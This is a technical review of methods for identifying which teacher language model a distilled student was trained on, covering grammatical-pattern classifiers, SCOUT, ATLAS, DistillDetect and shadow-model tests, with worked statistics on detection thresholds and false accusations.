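In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that text similarity alone does little to identify a student's teacher. They compared students' writing with that of five candidate teachers, using word counts and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare words by meaning. For a student of Llama3-8B that answered science questions, the word-count similarity was 0.54 with the true teacher and 0.56 with both Llama3-70B and Mixtral. On news summaries, word-count similarity was highest with the true teacher (0.71, against 0.60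 for the runner-up), but BERTScore was slightly higher for Llama3-70B. A classifier that used only similarity scores had an average AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Words are much more informative once a classifier has learned which ones to look at. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It correctly identified which model wrote a new response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each response hardly lowered the accuracy, so much of the signal must come from word choice rather than word order. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the responses.

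But identifying the model that wrote a text is easier than identifying that model's teacher. The classifier was trained on thousands of examples from the same models it had to identify. A student has its own vocabulary from pretraining and picks up only some of its teacher's habits, so an auditor needs features that pass from teacher to student.

### Turning sentences into grammatical patterns

One such feature is the order of parts of speech. A program called a tagger labels each word or punctuation mark with its grammatical role, using standard tags such as VB for a base-form verb, PRP for a personal pronoun, NNP for a proper noun and CD for a number. A pattern is a short run of consecutive tags. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) introduced the term "template" for a pattern that recurs at least a set number of times in a body of text.

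These are some of the patterns that Jang and colleagues found to be unusually common in one model's answers to maths problems:

| Text | Pattern | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "## Step 1" | `# # NNP CD` | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| "Let me try" | `VB PRP VB` | Qwen-3-8B |
| "Thus answer:" | `RB NN :` | GPT-OSS-120B |
| "Wait a minute," | `VB DT NN ,` | QwQ-32B-Preview |

"Let me try", "Let me start" and "Let me check" all have the same part-of-speech pattern, so the count captures the habit whatever the model is about to do. The tags do not have to be right, since a consistent error affects every model's text in the same way and does little harm. For example, the tagger treats "Step" as a proper noun, as it does "Compute" at the start of a sentence.

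Grammar and vocabulary are not fully separate here, though. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an older model, wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers to one set of maths problems. In the tags, this catchphrase looks like a distinctive grammatical pattern.

### PoS Templates: a classifier for grammar

Wadhwa and colleagues used such patterns to build a classifier to identify a student's teacher, which later work calls PoS (part-of-speech) Templates. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the candidate teachers were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. Each teacher generated training data for summarising texts, answering questions and following general instructions. For question answering, the students learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning along with the answer.

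The researchers then found the 50 most common four-tag patterns across all the teachers and recorded which ones occurred in each text. They trained a logistic regression to learn how strongly each pattern pointed to each teacher, then tested it on the students' writing. The table compares its accuracy with that of two other classifiers, one based on sequences of one to four words and one on BERT, an older language model. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.20.

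| Data | BERT | Word sequences | Grammatical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN-DailyMail) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Medical summaries (PubMed) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Film review summaries (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| QuaRel (questions about relationships between quantities) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
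| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

(The running text of the paper gives somewhat different figures for three of these, including 0.67 against 0.48 on CommonsenseQA, but the better method is the same each time.)

Grammar outperformed word sequences on six of the seven datasets, but by only two or three percentage points on three of those. Most of the improvement over plain similarity therefore seems to come from training a classifier at all, and grammar adds a further gain that varies across datasets.

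Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications of these accuracies "a bit unclear". An accuracy of 0.6 is three times what guessing would give, but it is far too low to accuse anyone from one text. Pooling many texts would help if the errors were random, but a classifier that regularly mistakes Llama3-8B's habits for Llama3-70B's would repeat the mistake on every batch. The researchers also warn that further fine-tuning, several teachers, or teachers that trained on the same data could obscure the patterns, and that their method assumes the true teacher is among the candidates.

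### SCOUT: measuring unusual closeness

Jang and colleagues developed SCOUT (Syntactic Calibration for Output-only Unreferenced Targets), which uses the same kind of patterns without training a classifier. A single response contains only a few of a teacher's patterns, so SCOUT combines many responses into a profile of each candidate teacher. Some candidates have such an ordinary style that every model seems close to them, so SCOUT also checks whether the student is closer to a candidate than other models are.

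The procedure has five steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the student and all candidates. Keep the first 2,000 characters of each response, tag them, and count every run of three, four or five tags.
2. Average each candidate's counts over all the prompts. This is the candidate's profile.
3. Drop the patterns that all candidates use about equally often.
4. For each prompt, measure the distance between the student's response and each candidate's profile.
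5. Calibrate these distances against the distances between the candidates themselves.

In step 3, SCOUT divides the standard deviation of a pattern's frequency across the candidates by its mean frequency, and discards the 15% of patterns with the lowest ratios. Suppose one pattern makes up 0.9%, 1.0% and 1.1% of three candidates' patterns. Its ratio is 0.08, so it is of little help in identifying which candidate wrote a text. Another pattern makes up 0.3% of one candidate's patterns and never occurs in the others' text. It is rarer, but its ratio is 1.41, so SCOUT keeps it.

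The test's reliability depends on the choice of 15%. Jang and colleagues tried seven values on three groups of students, and only 10% and 15% avoided false accusations in every group when they removed the true teacher from the candidates. The same values may not work for an auditor with a different set of candidates.

The distance in step 4 is

$$\delta_i(S,T_k)=1-\cos\big(\phi(S(x_i)),\,\Phi(T_k)\big)$$

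where $\phi(S(x_i))$ is the list of pattern counts in the student's response to prompt $x_i$, and $\Phi(T_k)$ is the profile of candidate $T_k$, both without the dropped patterns. The cosine compares proportions and ignores totals. The distance is 0 if the response uses the patterns in the same proportions as the profile, and 1 if they have no pattern in common.

### Calibrating the distances

In the last step, SCOUT treats every other candidate as if it were a suspect and measures its distance from $T_k$ in the same way. Two numbers come out of this. The first, $\mu_i(T_k)$, is the average distance of the other candidates' responses to prompt $i$ from the profile of $T_k$. The other, $\sigma(T_k)$, is the standard deviation of all those distances over all prompts. The final score is

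$$Z(S,T_k)=\frac{1}{\sigma(T_k)}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T_k)-\mu_i(T_k)\big]$$

and the candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the presumed teacher. The average is specific to each prompt because some prompts push every model away from its usual style, for instance by asking for a list.

Here is an invented example with two of the candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
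| Student's average distance | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Other candidates' average distance | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Spread $\sigma$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $Z$ | (0.40 − 0.55) / 0.05 = −3.0 | (0.38 − 0.39) / 0.05 = −0.2 |

The student is closest to B by raw distance, but the other candidates are nearly as close to B, so this closeness needs no special explanation. The other candidates are much further from A than the student is, so calibration reverses the ranking and A becomes the presumed teacher.

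$Z$ is useful for ranking candidates, but an auditor can't look up its p-value in a table of the normal distribution. Its numerator is an average over many responses, whereas the spread $\sigma$ measures how much the distances of single responses vary. A $Z$ of −3.0 therefore doesn't mean the result is three standard errors from chance.

Dividing by the spread matters when some candidates' distances vary more than others'. Jang and colleagues show this with ten students' answers to a single prompt. The raw distances identified the right teacher for eight students, subtracting the averages lowered this to seven, and dividing by the spread raised it to ten. This is only an illustration, since the full method pools 200 prompts.

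The calibration can remove only a candidate's closeness to models in general. If a student resembles one candidate for a reason specific to that pair, such as common ancestry, that resemblance stays in the score. The score also depends on which other candidates the auditor includes. Adding a model very close to candidate A lowers the average distance from A, which makes a student of A look less unusual.

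The paper also derives how many prompts are enough. Take the student's score on each prompt for a wrong candidate and subtract its score for the true teacher. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest average of this gap over all wrong candidates, and $L$ the widest range of the gap from one prompt to another. If the true teacher wins on the full collection of prompts, a random selection of $B$ of them gives the same winner with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whenever

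$$B\ \ge\ \frac{L^2}{2\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates. With ten candidates, an average gap of 2, a range of 12 and a 5% risk of error, 94 prompts are enough. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. The guarantee covers only an unlucky selection of prompts. If the wrong candidate wins on the full collection, more prompts will only confirm the mistake.

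### Checking for simpler explanations

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 19 small students that they built to the same design as Rawat and colleagues' controlled experiment. It identified the teacher of all 19. It was nearly as successful when it also had to decide whether any candidate was the teacher, and it still pointed to DeepSeek-R1 in public models that had been trained further. But the teachers differed in more than grammar, so they checked whether something simpler could explain the result.

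Length is an obvious suspect, since Qwen-3-8B's typical response was more than three times as long as Llama-3.3's. Keeping only the first 2,000 characters reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest typical responses from 3.26 to 1.08. The researchers then tried to identify the teachers by length alone:

| Method | Students of GPT-OSS-120B | Students of Qwen-3-8B | Students of Llama-3.3-70B |
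|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 100% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Number of tokens | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Number of lines | 50% | 50% | 42.9% |
| SCOUT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each measure of length worked for some teachers and failed for others. Within the first 2,000 characters, typical sentence length still ranged from 55 characters for GPT-OSS to 118 for Llama, which may contribute to the result. This is probably not a flaw, because sentence length is part of a model's style.

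A less obvious possible confound is temperature, which controls how often a model selects a less probable token. The teachers' defaults differed (1.0 for GPT-OSS, 0.6 for the other two), so the students might have inherited the effects of the setting instead of the teachers' own characteristics. The researchers therefore regenerated all the training responses with the same settings for every teacher and trained the students again. All 19 students still moved closer to their true teacher than to any other candidate. The average movement relative to the other candidates was 0.163, compared with 0.167 under the original settings.

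To test whether chance could explain the result, they reassigned the teachers among comparable students in all 15,552 possible ways. The true assignment gave the largest average movement, for a p-value of 1/15,552, or about 0.00006. They also trained students on GPT-OSS responses generated at three different temperatures. This changed the student's lead towards its teacher by 0.014 on average, while the lead varied by 0.193 between teachers. Sun and colleagues had already found that temperature is hard to identify from text. Their classifier could tell which of five temperatures had produced a response only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

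Formatting could be another shortcut, because Llama's headings stand out so much. When Jang and colleagues removed the markup, none of Llama's ten most characteristic patterns survived unchanged, but new ones replaced them because the text still contained phrases such as "Step 1: Define". Nine of Qwen's ten survived unchanged. They also varied which part of the response they used, and how much of it, in 24 combinations with and without markup. All 19 students had moved towards their teacher in every combination. The signal was strongest near the beginning of the response, so an auditor who cuts the opening lines as preamble would lose useful evidence.

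These checks deal with accidental differences between models but do not cover a developer who rewrites the teacher's responses to hide their origin before training on them.

### ATLAS: which family does the text resemble?

SCOUT compares the student with particular models on particular prompts. ATLAS, described in *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), instead learns how whole families of models write. Its main purpose is to identify which family wrote a given text, but the researchers also applied it to distillation.

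ATLAS starts with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, and freezes its weights. For each of three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), it creates a variant by adding a small number of parameters and training them to make that family's writing more probable. ATLAS uses the probabilities that these variants assign to the student's text, so it needs no probabilities from the student.

Let $s_k(y)$ be the average log-probability per token of text $y$ under the variant for family $k$, and $s_0(y)$ the same under the unmodified model. The score is

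$$z_k(y)=\frac{\big[s_k(y)-s_0(y)\big]-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

To obtain $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, the researchers compute the bracketed difference for texts by Mistral and Llama models, which belong to none of the three families, and take its average and standard deviation. Subtracting $s_0$ corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict, as in reference-based detection. The unrelated models serve the same purpose as SCOUT's calibration. ATLAS assigns each text to the family with the highest score. It also reports a rejection rate, the share of texts that none of the three variants predicts better than the unmodified model does.

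Ko and colleagues tested this on six public students whose publishers name the teacher. Each student wrote about 2,000 short texts, such as news articles and product reviews. The researchers added two models with no reported distillation from the three families. All figures are percentages of texts:

| Model or student's base model | Stated teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
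| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | 87.3 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 92.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 23.0 | 76.4 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4 | 10.6 | 76.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 6.1 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | None reported | 40.6 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 |
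| Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct | None reported | 37.7 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 74.6 |

ATLAS ranked the correct family first for all six students. Random guessing would have a 1 in 729 chance of doing this. The two students built on Qwen3-8B are the most convincing pair, because ATLAS correctly assigned them to different families even though they share a base model.

The test was favourable to ATLAS, however, because it had learned the three families' styles from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at least four of the six students had one of these models as their teacher. In the researchers' main experiment, where ATLAS had to identify which of five families had produced a text, its accuracy was 99.7% for the versions it had trained on and 84.3% for later ones. For later versions with new topics and a new style of prompt, accuracy fell to 74.3%.

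### Deployed models with no reported teacher

Ko and colleagues then applied ATLAS to 12 recent models whose developers report no teacher from these families:

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
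| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Grok-4.7 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| K-EXAONE-2.0 | 72.6 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| Motif-3 | 71.8 | 27.3 | 0.9 |
| A.X-K2 | 62.6 | 37.2 | 0.2 |
| Solar-Open2 | 59.2 | 40.0 | 0.8 |

Several of these shares are as high as those of the known students, and the rejection rates are at most 1.5%. Ko and colleagues describe the results as resemblance. They do not conclude that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on GPT's outputs or Kimi-K2.6 on Claude's, and they do not assume that the developers used distillation at all.

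There are good reasons for this restraint. The three shares always add up to 100%, so some family has to come first. The rejection rate is supposed to catch models that resemble none of the three, and it was high for Falcon3 and Granite, but both are small, older models. Recent models may all write more like GPT, Claude and Gemini than like an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, whatever they were trained on. A better comparison would be a recent, capable model that was certainly not trained on output from any of the three, if such a model exists.

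The Claude results need particular care because when ATLAS misattributed text from newer versions in the main experiment, it mostly attributed it to Claude. It assigned 32.5% of the text by newer Gemini models to Claude, and 52.5% when the topics were also new. For newer GPT models, the figures were 13.7% and 24.2%. That experiment used more families and a different scoring rule, so its error rates may not apply to the deployed models. Still, a model that had picked up the style of a recent Gemini could plausibly be mistaken for a student of Claude.

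### Why resemblance is weaker than proof of training

Two models can write alike even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Both may have learned from a third model, or from web pages that people wrote with the help of the same chatbot. A developer may also have used an outside model as a judge, and training on its judgments could shift the student towards the judge's style even if the judge wrote none of the training responses.

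Rawat and colleagues think that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. Such earlier distillation could make the correct answer in a controlled test uncertain. They therefore chose mainly models from different American companies, where legal constraints limit distillation between competitors. They also included Qwen models, but acknowledged that earlier distillation was harder to rule out for these.

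Similarity between two models' text also doesn't show which model may have learned from the other. Release dates often settle this, but not when two companies develop their models at the same time.

SCOUT and ATLAS compare the student with other models as they are now. They have no reference checkpoint with which to remove any resemblance that existed before the training in question, so Jang and colleagues say that a low $Z$ does not by itself establish distillation. When Jang and colleagues added other students of DeepSeek-R1 to the candidates, SCOUT usually chose one of those students over R1 itself.

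If an older release of the same model is still available, an auditor with only text can use it as a rough baseline, sending both releases the same prompts to see whether the newer one has moved towards a candidate teacher. Jang and colleagues use this comparison to follow models whose training history is public. A sudden shift between releases is more informative than resemblance alone, though it could still come from an indirect source. The share of Claude-like text shifted this way between two MiniMax models, from 93.8% in M2.7-Turbo to 43.6% in M3. Something in MiniMax's training probably changed between them, but an auditor can't tell what from the percentages.

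## Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

An auditor can pick the teacher out of a set of candidates as long as it scores higher than the others. To decide whether any candidate was the teacher, the auditor also needs to know how large a lead the top candidate would have if none of them was. This lead is hard to determine because it depends on the student, the candidates and how the auditor measures resemblance. Partly for this reason, Shi and colleagues had their image tests choose between candidates, which doesn't require the calibrated score and cut-off that a yes-or-no verdict does.

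Suppose the best candidate leads the runner-up by 0.10. That lead is strong evidence that the candidate was the teacher if students whose real teacher is not among the candidates typically show a lead of 0.02, but it is no evidence if they often show 0.15, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

### Testing the margin

Rawat and colleagues base the decision on the margin $\delta=\bar s_1-\bar s_2$, where $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ are the average scores of the best candidate and the runner-up. They expect a true teacher to stand well clear of the rest, and the other candidates to score more alike once the teacher is gone. (Two genuine teachers can also leave a small margin, since each may be the other's runner-up.) Their rule works like this:

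1. Take students with known teachers and compute each one's margin twice, with the teacher in the candidate pool and with the teacher removed. Try every observed margin as the threshold $\tau$, and keep the value with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
2. For the suspect, take the difference $d_i$ between the scores of the top two candidates on each probe prompt. The average of these differences is the margin.
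3. Test whether the margin is significantly larger than $\tau$, using

$$t=\frac{\delta-\tau}{s_d/\sqrt N}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $N$ the number of prompts. If the differences are clearly not normally distributed, use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with ranks.

4. Multiply the p-value by $K-1$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. The winner is the winner because it scored highest, so some of its lead may be luck.
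5. Repeat everything with a second set of prompts. Report distillation only if the corrected p-value is below 0.05 both times and the same candidate wins both times.

In an invented example, an auditor uses 200 prompts and finds a margin of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.30, against a threshold of 0.067. The standard error is 0.021, so $t$ is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.007. With four candidates the corrected p-value is 0.02, which is low enough for a finding against the suspect on this set of prompts. With ten candidates it rises to 0.06, and the auditor can no longer make that finding.

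The comparison with $\tau$ matters because, with 200 prompts, even a very small margin can differ significantly from zero. In the same example, a margin of 0.05 would be below the threshold but, with four candidates, would still have a corrected p-value of 0.03 against zero. Rawat and colleagues warn that such small but significant margins occur in models that were never distilled.

A tiny p-value in this test means that another sample of similar prompts would almost certainly also give a margin above $\tau$. It is not evidence that $\tau$ was set correctly. $\tau$ also depends on the choice of F1, which gives a missed teacher and a false accusation equal weight. An auditor who thinks a false accusation is worse should set $\tau$ higher.

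### How well a threshold carries over to other models

Rawat and colleagues tried the rule on their 19 controlled students. They tested each student with two sets of prompts, and with its teacher either included among the candidates or removed, which makes 76 cases. The seven released students of DeepSeek-R1 add another 28. The right answer is "yes" in half the cases, so guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

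The best single threshold for the controlled students was 0.067. It gave the right answer in 65 of the 76 cases (86%), but the researchers had chosen it using those same cases. On the released models, it was right in 15 of 28 cases (54%), hardly better than a coin toss.

Most of those errors were probably false alarms. In later tests with refitted thresholds, the only R1 margin below the threshold was 0.105, which is still above the fixed threshold of 0.067. The fixed threshold therefore probably accepted nearly every case in which R1 was present. If so, it must also have accepted nearly every case in which R1 was absent, because it produced only 15 correct answers.

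The researchers then refitted the threshold several times, each time leaving out some models and testing it on those. In one version, they left out all students built on one base model, to test the threshold on a new kind of student. In the other, they left out all students of one teacher. They counted a student as a false positive if the test attributed it to another candidate after they removed its real teacher.

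| True teacher | Students detected | Correct cases, new student | Correct cases, new teacher | False positives, new student | False positives, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6/6 | 24/24 | 15/24 | 0/6 | 4/6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6/6 | 22/24 | 15/24 | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1/7 | 17/28 | 16/28 | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| All | 13/19 | 63/76 | 46/76 | 0/19 | 5/19 |

A threshold works fairly well when fitted on other students of the same teachers (83% of cases), but poorly when fitted on other teachers (61%). In the latter case, the wrong model is identified as the teacher for about a quarter of the students.

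### Why the teacher sets the size of the signal

Llama-3.3 shows the gap between identification and detection most clearly. It ranked first for all seven of its students, but the same scores led to a detection for only one. Its corrected p-values ranged from $6\times10^{-34}$ to 1.0. The evidence was very strong for one student, and the margins for the other six were too small to pass.

Rawat and colleagues found that the size of the signal depends far more on the teacher than on the student, probably because some teachers change the student more than others. GPT-OSS and Qwen-3-8B write out long reasoning, which a small model would not normally produce, so training on it makes that kind of text much more probable. Llama writes ordinary worked solutions. The base models could presumably write similar solutions already, so training on Llama's changed them less.

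This makes a shared threshold wrong in both directions. If the calibration set contains mainly reasoning teachers, the threshold is too high for Llama's students. If Llama's small margins lower the threshold, it is too low for students of the reasoning teachers, whose margins can be substantial even when the real teacher is not among the candidates. For instance, a student of GPT-OSS has learned to reason at length, and once GPT-OSS is removed, Qwen-3-8B is the only candidate that does so, which may be enough to make it stand out. The researchers call their explanation suggestive because the experiment had only three teachers.

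The strength of a teacher's signal also depends on what the auditor measures. When Jang and colleagues compared grammatical patterns instead of probabilities, Llama's students had the largest average lead towards their teacher (0.258, against 0.140 for Qwen's and 0.065 for GPT-OSS's). Llama's headings are easy to see in the grammar even though learning them barely changes the loss. An auditor with access to both text and probabilities therefore has good reason to run both kinds of test, because one may clearly detect a teacher that the other barely picks up.

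Refitting the threshold helped a lot on the released models. Rawat and colleagues held out each of the seven R1 students in turn, set the threshold using the other six, and tested it on the one held out. This gave the right answer in 26 of 28 cases, detected six of the seven students, and produced no false positives with R1 removed. However, the smallest corrected p-value for a substitute was 0.078, not far from 0.05. Because all seven students have the same teacher, the experiment doesn't test whether the threshold works for other teachers.

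The only missed detection was for s1.1-32B. R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, but on the OMI prompts its margin of 0.105 was below the refitted threshold of 0.176. The result on the s1 prompts was highly significant, with a corrected p-value of $8.5\times10^{-34}$, but it is less trustworthy because, as Jang and colleagues note, this model's training data contain those prompts. Requiring both sets to agree caused the miss, but it also kept the verdict from resting on prompts the student had already seen.

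An auditor should calibrate on known students of the suspected teacher. If none exist, the auditor can distill a few small models from that teacher and measure their margins with and without the teacher among the candidates.

### Detection and abstention from text alone

SCOUT decides in much the same way. It names the candidate with the lowest $Z$ if the gap to the second-lowest reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Jang and colleagues tested this on the 19 maths students and on another 19 that they trained on conversation data. They also ran DistillDetect on both groups, giving it the correct earlier checkpoints.

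| | SCOUT, maths | DistillDetect, maths | SCOUT, conversation | DistillDetect, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students detected | 18/19 | 11/19 | 15/19 | 13/19 |
| Correct cases, new student | 74/76 | 57/76 | 68/76 | 54/76 |
| Correct cases, new teacher | 58/76 | 43/76 | 69/76 | 38/76 |
| False positives, new student | 0/19 | 3/19 | 0/19 | 5/19 |
| False positives, new teacher | 0/19 | 10/19 | 0/19 | 12/19 |

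SCOUT did better on every line, despite having less access to the student. Its threshold still worked less well when the maths teacher was new, and correct cases fell from 74 to 58. The extra errors were either missed teachers or false alarms on only one of the two prompt sets, so SCOUT made no false accusation about any student.

DistillDetect's thresholds carry over badly, but this explains only part of SCOUT's advantage. Jang and colleagues also compared the methods using thresholds chosen in hindsight to detect as many students as possible without any false positives. SCOUT detected 19 of 19 maths students and 17 of 19 conversation students, while DistillDetect detected 13 and 12. In a further group of 21 maths students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, SCOUT detected 20 and DistillDetect 11.

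The DistillDetect results for maths are worse in the rerun than in the original paper. The paper reported 13 detections, with 0 false positives for new students and 5 for new teachers. When someone else repeated the experiment with newly trained students of the same design, they found 11 detections, with 3 false positives for new students and 10 for new teachers. With 19 students in each experiment, neither increase in false positives is statistically significant by itself, but the change from 0/19 to 3/19 shows that the false positive rate for new students was not reliably zero.

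SCOUT's own counts of zero call for the same caution, because they hold only at some settings of its pattern filter. When the filter discarded 25% of the patterns instead of the standard 15%, SCOUT identified a substitute as the teacher for 13 of the 19 maths students when the threshold came from other students, and for all 19 when it came from other teachers. At 50%, it did so for none. Because the results change so unpredictably with the setting, an auditor would need to check it on students whose teachers are known before relying on the method.

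Jang and colleagues also asked two general-purpose language models, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Solar Pro 4, which candidate a response resembled. Each detected 15 of the 19 maths students, more than DistillDetect did. But Mistral Medium 3.1 wrongly identified a substitute as the teacher for six students, and Solar Pro 4 did so for four.

When SCOUT abstains, the student's current text does not single out any candidate, but one of the candidates may still have supplied responses at an earlier stage of training.

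### Comparing the suspect with models trained both ways

Chen and Du instead train shadow models, half of them with the suspected teacher's reasoning in the training data and half without it. This method tests one suspected teacher at a time, so the auditor doesn't need a threshold on the margin between candidates.

Single examples were almost useless at the low false alarm rates that an accusation requires. If the auditor accepted false alarms on 5% of the independent models' examples, the log-probability of one reasoning trace revealed a distilled model only 8.6% of the time. The detection rate was 9.8% using the model's uncertainty about each next token, and 7.3% using how often its most likely token matched the teacher's. Each of the three measures completely separated the distilled models from the independent ones when added up over all 500 examples.

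The p-value comes from counting. If the auditor has $M$ independent shadow models, and $\Lambda$ is a model's total evidence over all examples, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{independent models with }\Lambda\ge\Lambda_{\text{suspect}}\}}{M+1}$$

Even if the suspect scores far above every independent model, $p$ cannot be smaller than $1/(M+1)$:

| Independent shadow models | Smallest possible p-value |
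|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.020 |

This requires many more models when there are several suspected teachers. To test ten candidates with an overall error rate of 5%, the auditor would need a p-value below 0.005 for one of them. The auditor would therefore need about 200 independent models, four times as many as Chen and Du trained, plus a set of distilled models for each candidate.

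The limit also affects how to read their test of evasion. They trained suspects on paraphrased versions of the teacher's reasoning, and the method still flagged all of them at the 5% level. However, this experiment had only 20 shadow models of each kind, so the result means that none of 20 independent models scored as high as the suspect. Paraphrasing moved the suspects' scores into the gap between the independent and distilled shadow models, and moved them further when another model, Mistral, did the paraphrasing. The groups separated cleanly again once the distilled shadow models were also trained on paraphrased text, but an auditor can arrange this only after guessing what the developer did.

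Counting gives a valid p-value only if an innocent suspect is interchangeable with the independent models. That is a strong assumption about a real company's model, which will have a different base and different training data. The same calculation is easier to justify in tests for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a provider adds to its text using a secret key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) compares the provider's real key with decoy keys from the same generator. If the suspect never trained on the watermarked text, the real key and the decoys are interchangeable by design. A p-value of 0.001 requires 999 decoys, but each decoy needs only new text from the teacher, not an extra training run.

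Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use shadow models in *Distillation Lineage Inspector* (DLI). According to Jang and colleagues, DLI checks one hypothesised teacher and has a version that needs only text from the suspect, not token probabilities. For that version, the auditor must still distil shadow models and train an auditing model, so most of the work remains.

### How often a positive verdict is right

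The probability that an accusation is correct depends on the test's detection rate, its false positive rate, and how likely it was, before the test, that the teacher was in the candidate pool.

In the original DistillDetect results for new teachers, the test had 13/19 detections and 5/19 false positives. If the pool contained the teacher in 100 of 1,000 audits, these rates would give about 68 correct detections in those 100 audits and about 237 false positives in the other 900. Only about 22% of the 305 positive results would be correct.

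In general, if $\pi$ is the prior probability that the teacher is in the pool, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the probability that a positive verdict is right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

With the same error rates and a prior of 50%, a positive verdict raises the probability that the teacher was in the pool to 72%. Evidence that raises the prior, such as a leaked document or a suspicious pattern of API use, can therefore matter more than the test. A negative verdict is only mildly reassuring, since with a prior of 10% it lowers the probability to about 4.5%.

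SCOUT had no false positives among 19 students, but this doesn't mean that its rate is zero. If the true rate were 15%, a run of 19 students without a false positive would still happen about 5% of the time, because $0.85^{19}\approx0.05$. These are the results for a prior of 10% under different assumptions:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Positive verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
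| 13/19 (DistillDetect, new teachers) | 5/19 | 22% |
| 18/19 (SCOUT, maths) | 15% | 41% |
| 18/19 (SCOUT, maths) | 5% | 68% |
| 18/19 (SCOUT, maths) | 1% | 91% |

The 5% row is roughly the upper limit if one pools all three groups that Jang and colleagues tested, which together had no false positives among 59 students. But pooling assumes the students are independent, which they aren't, because they share the same few teachers and candidates.

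For 95% of accusations to be right at this prior, SCOUT's false positive rate would have to be about 0.55% or lower. To show that with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test around 540 independent students and get no false positives.

They would also need more varied students. In these controlled experiments, the only cases without a teacher in the pool are students of a teacher that the researchers had removed. The results therefore don't show how often the tests would wrongly identify a teacher for a model that was not distilled from anyone. That rate could well be lower, since such a model has not moved towards any teacher's style, but an auditor would need to test this.

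## Testing a model that was trained further after distillation

The students in those experiments were audited right after distillation. Outside experiments, students are often trained further before an audit, sometimes by someone other than the original developer, because anyone can download a public model and continue to train it. Later training can weaken the evidence of a teacher or replace it with evidence of another one. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether the later training includes text from another model.

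DeepScaleR-1.5B is a typical case. It began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model $S^{(0)}$. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model on R1's responses to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the distilled student $S^{(1)}$. Another group then trained the student with reinforcement learning to make DeepScaleR-1.5B, $S^{(2)}$. All three versions are public, so researchers can compare them. If a company releases only the final model, an outside auditor can collect the text that model generates and perhaps its token probabilities, but can't see the training data, the number of stages, or the model as it was just after distillation.

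### Twelve descendants of R1's students

Jang and colleagues tested twelve public models of this kind, five built on R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and seven on its 7-billion-parameter student. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning, with rewards or self-play, and had not been trained on new responses from R1, so only they test whether the evidence lasts without further training on R1's outputs. The other two were trained on R1's outputs again, Light-R1-7B-DS through another round of SFT and R1-Distill-7B-ThinkPO through preference optimization that favored R1's responses.

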